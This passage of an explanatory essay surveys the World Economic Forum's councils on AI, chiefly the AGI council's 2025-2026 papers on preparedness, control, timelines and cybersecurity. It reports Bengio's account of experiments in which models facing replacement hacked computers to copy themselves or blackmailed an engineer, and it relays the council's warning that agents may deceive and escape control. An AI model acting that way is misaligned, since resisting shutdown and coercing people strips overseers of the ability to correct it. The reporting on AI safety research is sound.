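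The successor council, in the 2016-2018 term, planned a curriculum on ethics and agreed to advise the UAE's new AI ministry informally. The UAE had appointed Omar Al Olama minister of state for AI and announced a national AI strategy in October 2017, a month before the Dubai meeting, so the agreement did not influence the strategy. The council may have influenced what the minister did next, but a minister who listens to many foreign experts would find it hard to say afterwards which of them had affected his or her decisions.

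The most concrete text on AI from that term came from the council on human rights. In March 2018 it published *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning*, which set out four principles for machine learning, the technique by which software learns patterns from data. Under these principles, developers should seek input from the people their system will affect. They should decide what fairness means for that system before they build it. They should disclose when a machine is making decisions that affect someone's rights, and be able to explain those decisions. People whom the system harms should have a way to get redress. The principles are general, but a company could check its own practice against them, which was not possible with most statements on AI ethics from those years.

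It is unclear whether AI had its own council in the one-year term of 2018-2019. The 2020-2022 term included a council on "Artificial Intelligence for Humanity". Its main paper, *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2022, just as the extended term ended. The subject was still fairness, but with more attention to who gets to build AI systems and who benefits from them.

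ChatGPT came out five months later, and the next council took up a different problem. For the 2023-2024 term, the World Economic Forum asked how to understand and harness "stronger forms of artificial intelligence", such as foundation models. Developers train these large models once on very broad data and then adapt them to many uses. According to the Forum's *Our Reports*, this council, on the future of AI, produced a white paper on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "shared human goals", which assumes considerable agreement about those goals. The following council has been more concerned with whether people can keep control of the systems.

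### The council on AGI

The current council's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal known for his warnings about AI, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's systems. He now chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence with the support of many governments. Murakami is executive director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body. Neither of them works for a company that builds the leading models.

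The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, the council's web page, lists the co-chairs and the council manager but no other members. This omission matters more than it would for a subject with less money at stake, because a handful of companies have enormous sums riding on artificial general intelligence and readers can't tell how many people from those companies, if any, sit on the council.

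The council belongs to the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence. Its first manager was Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety specialist in the centre's San Francisco office, and its page now lists Audrey Duet as manager. In February 2026 Larsen told Radio Davos, the Forum's podcast, "I'm leading what's called a Global Future Council on AGI", before mentioning the co-chairs. The remark was casual and is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that council managers do more than administrative work.

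The Forum's guiding question covers both how to explore the path to AGI and "the critical role of open source" in dealing with the consequences. The five papers address the first part. Judging by their titles and the Forum's summaries, none is about open source, although it was the only specific policy issue in the question. AI researchers are sharply divided over whether to publish a model's workings or keep them secret, so the members may have failed to agree, or they may have found other subjects more urgent.

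Larsen also gave the council's working definition of AGI as a system that can do tasks requiring human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings". Some other definitions are stricter. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, requires AI to match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The council's definition doesn't specify how many settings make up "a range", and it leaves out physical work. Larsen conceded that some systems already met it to some extent, but thought they still lacked the generality to move between tasks as people do.

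The council also expects AGI to come gradually. Larsen described a "jagged" intelligence that is superhuman in some areas and weak in others. He contrasted this with the singularity, a hypothetical moment when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow. If AGI does come gradually, there may be no specific day on which it arrives.

The Forum's council on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio co-chairs, has some use simply because official bodies have been slow to take up the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a slide presentation for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, quotes Bengio on the UN's AI panel, which has no working group on AGI. Bengio also reported pushback there against discussing risks that critics regard as hypothetical.

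### The papers of October 2025 and April 2026

Larsen called the council's papers short briefings that take a stance. Five of them in ten months is a fast pace for this network.

The World Economic Forum published the first, *Preparing for Artificial General Intelligence*, in October 2025, the month of the Dubai meeting. It covers changing forecasts, new risks, AI that does AI research on its own, and competition between developers. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described AI's role in AI research as a loop in which developers use models that are good at coding and research to build the next generation of models, which are better at both. He added that chips and training time limit how fast this loop can run. If the loop does speed up, governments have less time to respond to each new model, while competition gives every developer a reason not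 to wait for them. The council's recommendations to governments, industry and researchers aim to increase transparency, safety and international coordination.

In April 2026 the council addressed coordination in a separate paper, *International Collaboration and Strategic Competition*. It argues that the stakes of AGI are global, so countries need a common framework for governing it and managing the risks. According to the Forum's summary, this would bring resilience, competitiveness and widely shared prosperity. Competitiveness is hard to promise to every country. They can all become more productive, but much of the race for AGI is about being ahead of someone else, and a government that believes a lead would be decisive has little reason to give it up for a framework. Cooperation between rivals usually depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing, which is hard with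 software. Any practical framework has to solve that problem before the shared benefits become relevant.

*Agency, Misalignment and Control*, from the same month, deals with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The council warns that as agents gain autonomy, they may pursue goals people didn't intend (misalignment), they may deceive, and people may lose control of them. It makes recommendations for developers, adopters and policy-makers.

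Bengio had made the case more vividly in an interview at Davos, which the World Economic Forum (2026) wrote up in April. In experiments, models that learned a newer system would replace them showed "all kinds of bad behaviours". According to Bengio, a model might hack other computers to copy itself, or blackmail the engineer in charge of the replacement. Bengio gave two reasons: models learn by imitating people, who want to survive, and a model needs to stay in operation to complete the mission it was given. Developers could address the first by changing what models learn from, but that won't help much with the second, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being switched off.

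Of the three audiences, adopters are probably the most likely to follow the council's advice. Few of the Forum's partner companies build advanced models, but many are buying agents and deciding how much access to give them. On the podcast, Larsen gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users can connect to their email and calendar. Each connection gives attackers another way in, and Larsen would not have felt comfortable exposing personal data to OpenClaw. Companies can act on such a warning without waiting for a treaty or a law, and the Forum has better access to them than most safety researchers do.

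### Preparing without a forecast

The May 2026 paper, *Timelines and Policy Preparedness*, has the clearest argument of the five. AGI could transform economies, labour markets, national security and the balance of power, but nobody knows when, and governments use that uncertainty as a reason to delay. The council argues that policy-makers should plan for several scenarios rather than wait for a prediction, take "no-regrets" actions that are worthwhile however AI develops, and base their rules on evidence as it comes in.

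Experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive, and a government that waits for them to agree will wait a long time. At Davos, Amodei roughly stood by his earlier forecast that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Negele and colleagues find it plausible that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

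A simple calculation helps show how much it can do without taking a view. Suppose a measure costs *c* a year and would avert a loss of *B* if AGI arrived while the measure was in place. Having it ready in a given year is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that AGI arrives that year, so *p* has to be greater than *c*/*B*.

A no-regrets action has benefits that at least equal its costs even if AGI never arrives, so the council is right about such actions whatever the value of *p*. One example is better protection for hospital computer networks, which ordinary criminals already attack.

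The case for cheap measures is nearly as strong. An emergency team that costs $50 million a year and would avert $5 billion in damage breaks even if the chance of needing it is 1 per cent a year. If Hassabis's 50 per cent is spread evenly over five years, the chance is about 10 per cent a year, ten times that threshold, so someone much more sceptical than Hassabis could still support the team.

The forecast does matter for expensive measures. If a measure costs $1 billion a year for the same benefit, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A government using Hassabis's numbers should wait, while one that shares Amodei's expectations would probably start now. Both need to know roughly how likely AGI is in the years when the measure would be ready, though they don't need an exact date. Scenario planning doesn't remove this need, because somebody still has to decide which scenarios to fund.

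The paper's conclusion is limited because no-regrets actions are by definition the ones that a sensible government would take anyway. The council's reasons for acting include a shift in global power. If the stakes are as high as the council thinks, a government could take every no-regrets action and still be unprepared, because the important decisions are probably the ones with serious downsides, such as whether to restrict the training of the most powerful models or rebuild a tax system that depends on wages.

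The paper's explanation for delay, uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, is also open to doubt. The pushback that Bengio described at the UN seems to have been about whether the risks are real, and planning around dates will not settle that. Competition is another obvious cause, as the council's own April paper suggests. A government that fears falling behind will hesitate to restrain its companies even if it is sure that AGI is close.

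Like the council's paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) argues for no-regrets action while timelines remain uncertain. It grew out of a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 and came out four months before the council's paper, so the idea was already in circulation. The agreement between the two papers is not fully independent evidence, because the federation held the forum with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 weapons letter, and Bengio was an early signatory of the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.

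One way to handle expensive measures is to agree on them now and act only when an indicator crosses a set threshold. In February, Larsen listed "AGI and policy triggers" among the council's subjects, with the labour market as an example. Triggers rely on a measurement instead of a forecast, and they work only if the indicator moves early enough to leave time for a response. The council's next paper is about an indicator that might move early enough.

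### Cybersecurity as a warning sign

*Cybersecurity as an early indicator of frontier AI capabilities* came out in July 2026. The council claims that new abilities in the most advanced models may first become visible in cyberattacks and in defences against them, rather than in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. On that basis, it recommends steps to strengthen global preparedness and governance.

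The council has good reason to watch this field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers with no connection to the World Economic Forum, considers it clear that AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, including finding unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. The test can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, but real computer systems will continue to present harder problems.

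The same body also argues that the latest models' abilities fit long-term trends, including one on a software engineering benchmark, rather than marking a sudden jump. If so, anyone following the benchmarks could have anticipated them. The developers have some interest in making their progress look predictable, but others can easily check a trend line.

The contrast between cybersecurity and benchmarks is also less sharp than the council makes it, because using hacking ability as an indicator requires measuring it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this with a careful benchmark. It estimates how long each test task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The institute acknowledges that the tasks cover only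 some of the skills that matter in a real attack.

It is harder to say whether AI's cyber ability predicts progress in other areas. Hassabis pointed out at Davos that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can verify the result, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. Hacking is also easy to verify, since a break-in either works or it doesn't, which would explain why AI improved at it early. If so, a leap in hacking would be a poor guide to how soon AI will manage a laboratory or a company. The indicator therefore looks like a sound trigger for policy on cyberattacks, but it could trigger policy on jobs years too soon.

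### AI's share of the network

The AGI council is one of 37. If it has the usual 20 or so members, it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the network's 700-odd experts. The podcast's host put the size of a council at "a dozen or so", which would make the share less than 2 per cent.

Other councils deal partly with AI. Six of the World Economic Forum's 35 preliminary council descriptions for the current term mention it by name, including those for generative biology and information integrity. The council on data frontiers works on synthetic data, which is artificially generated data that developers can use to train AI when real data is scarce or private. The description of the council on jobs and frontier technologies covers many of the same topics without using the term "AI".

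Robotics, which shared a council with AI in 2014, now has its own. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Autonomous Systems* page lists Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, and Vanessa Evers of the University of Twente as co-chairs. The council studies how people and robots can work together safely, and has published one briefing paper. It belongs to a different centre from the AGI council. This division is reasonable, though an AI agent that can operate a computer may soon operate machines too.

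Two other Forum bodies are easy to confuse with these councils because of their names. The Forum set up the Global AI Council in 2019, outside the network. Its co-chairs were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China. Stuart Russell was also involved, co-leading a project that brought together economists, AI researchers and science fiction writers to imagine a good life in an economy where machines do most of the work. The resulting report, *Positive AI Economic Futures*, came out in 2021, four years before the Forum had a council on AGI.

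The AI Governance Alliance, which the Forum now calls the AI Global Alliance, dates from 2023. According to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum* profile, it has over 600 members from more than 460 organisations, making it about 30 times the size of the AGI council and nearly as large as the whole council network. Larsen led the alliance's work on safe systems while running the AGI council, so the two groups can easily share ideas and drafts, and agreement between their papers shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

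Even official biographies can be unclear about which body they mean. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Al Olama, the UAE minister whom the 2017 council had agreed to advise, as a member of the Forum's "AI Governance Council", which probably means either the Global AI Council or the alliance.
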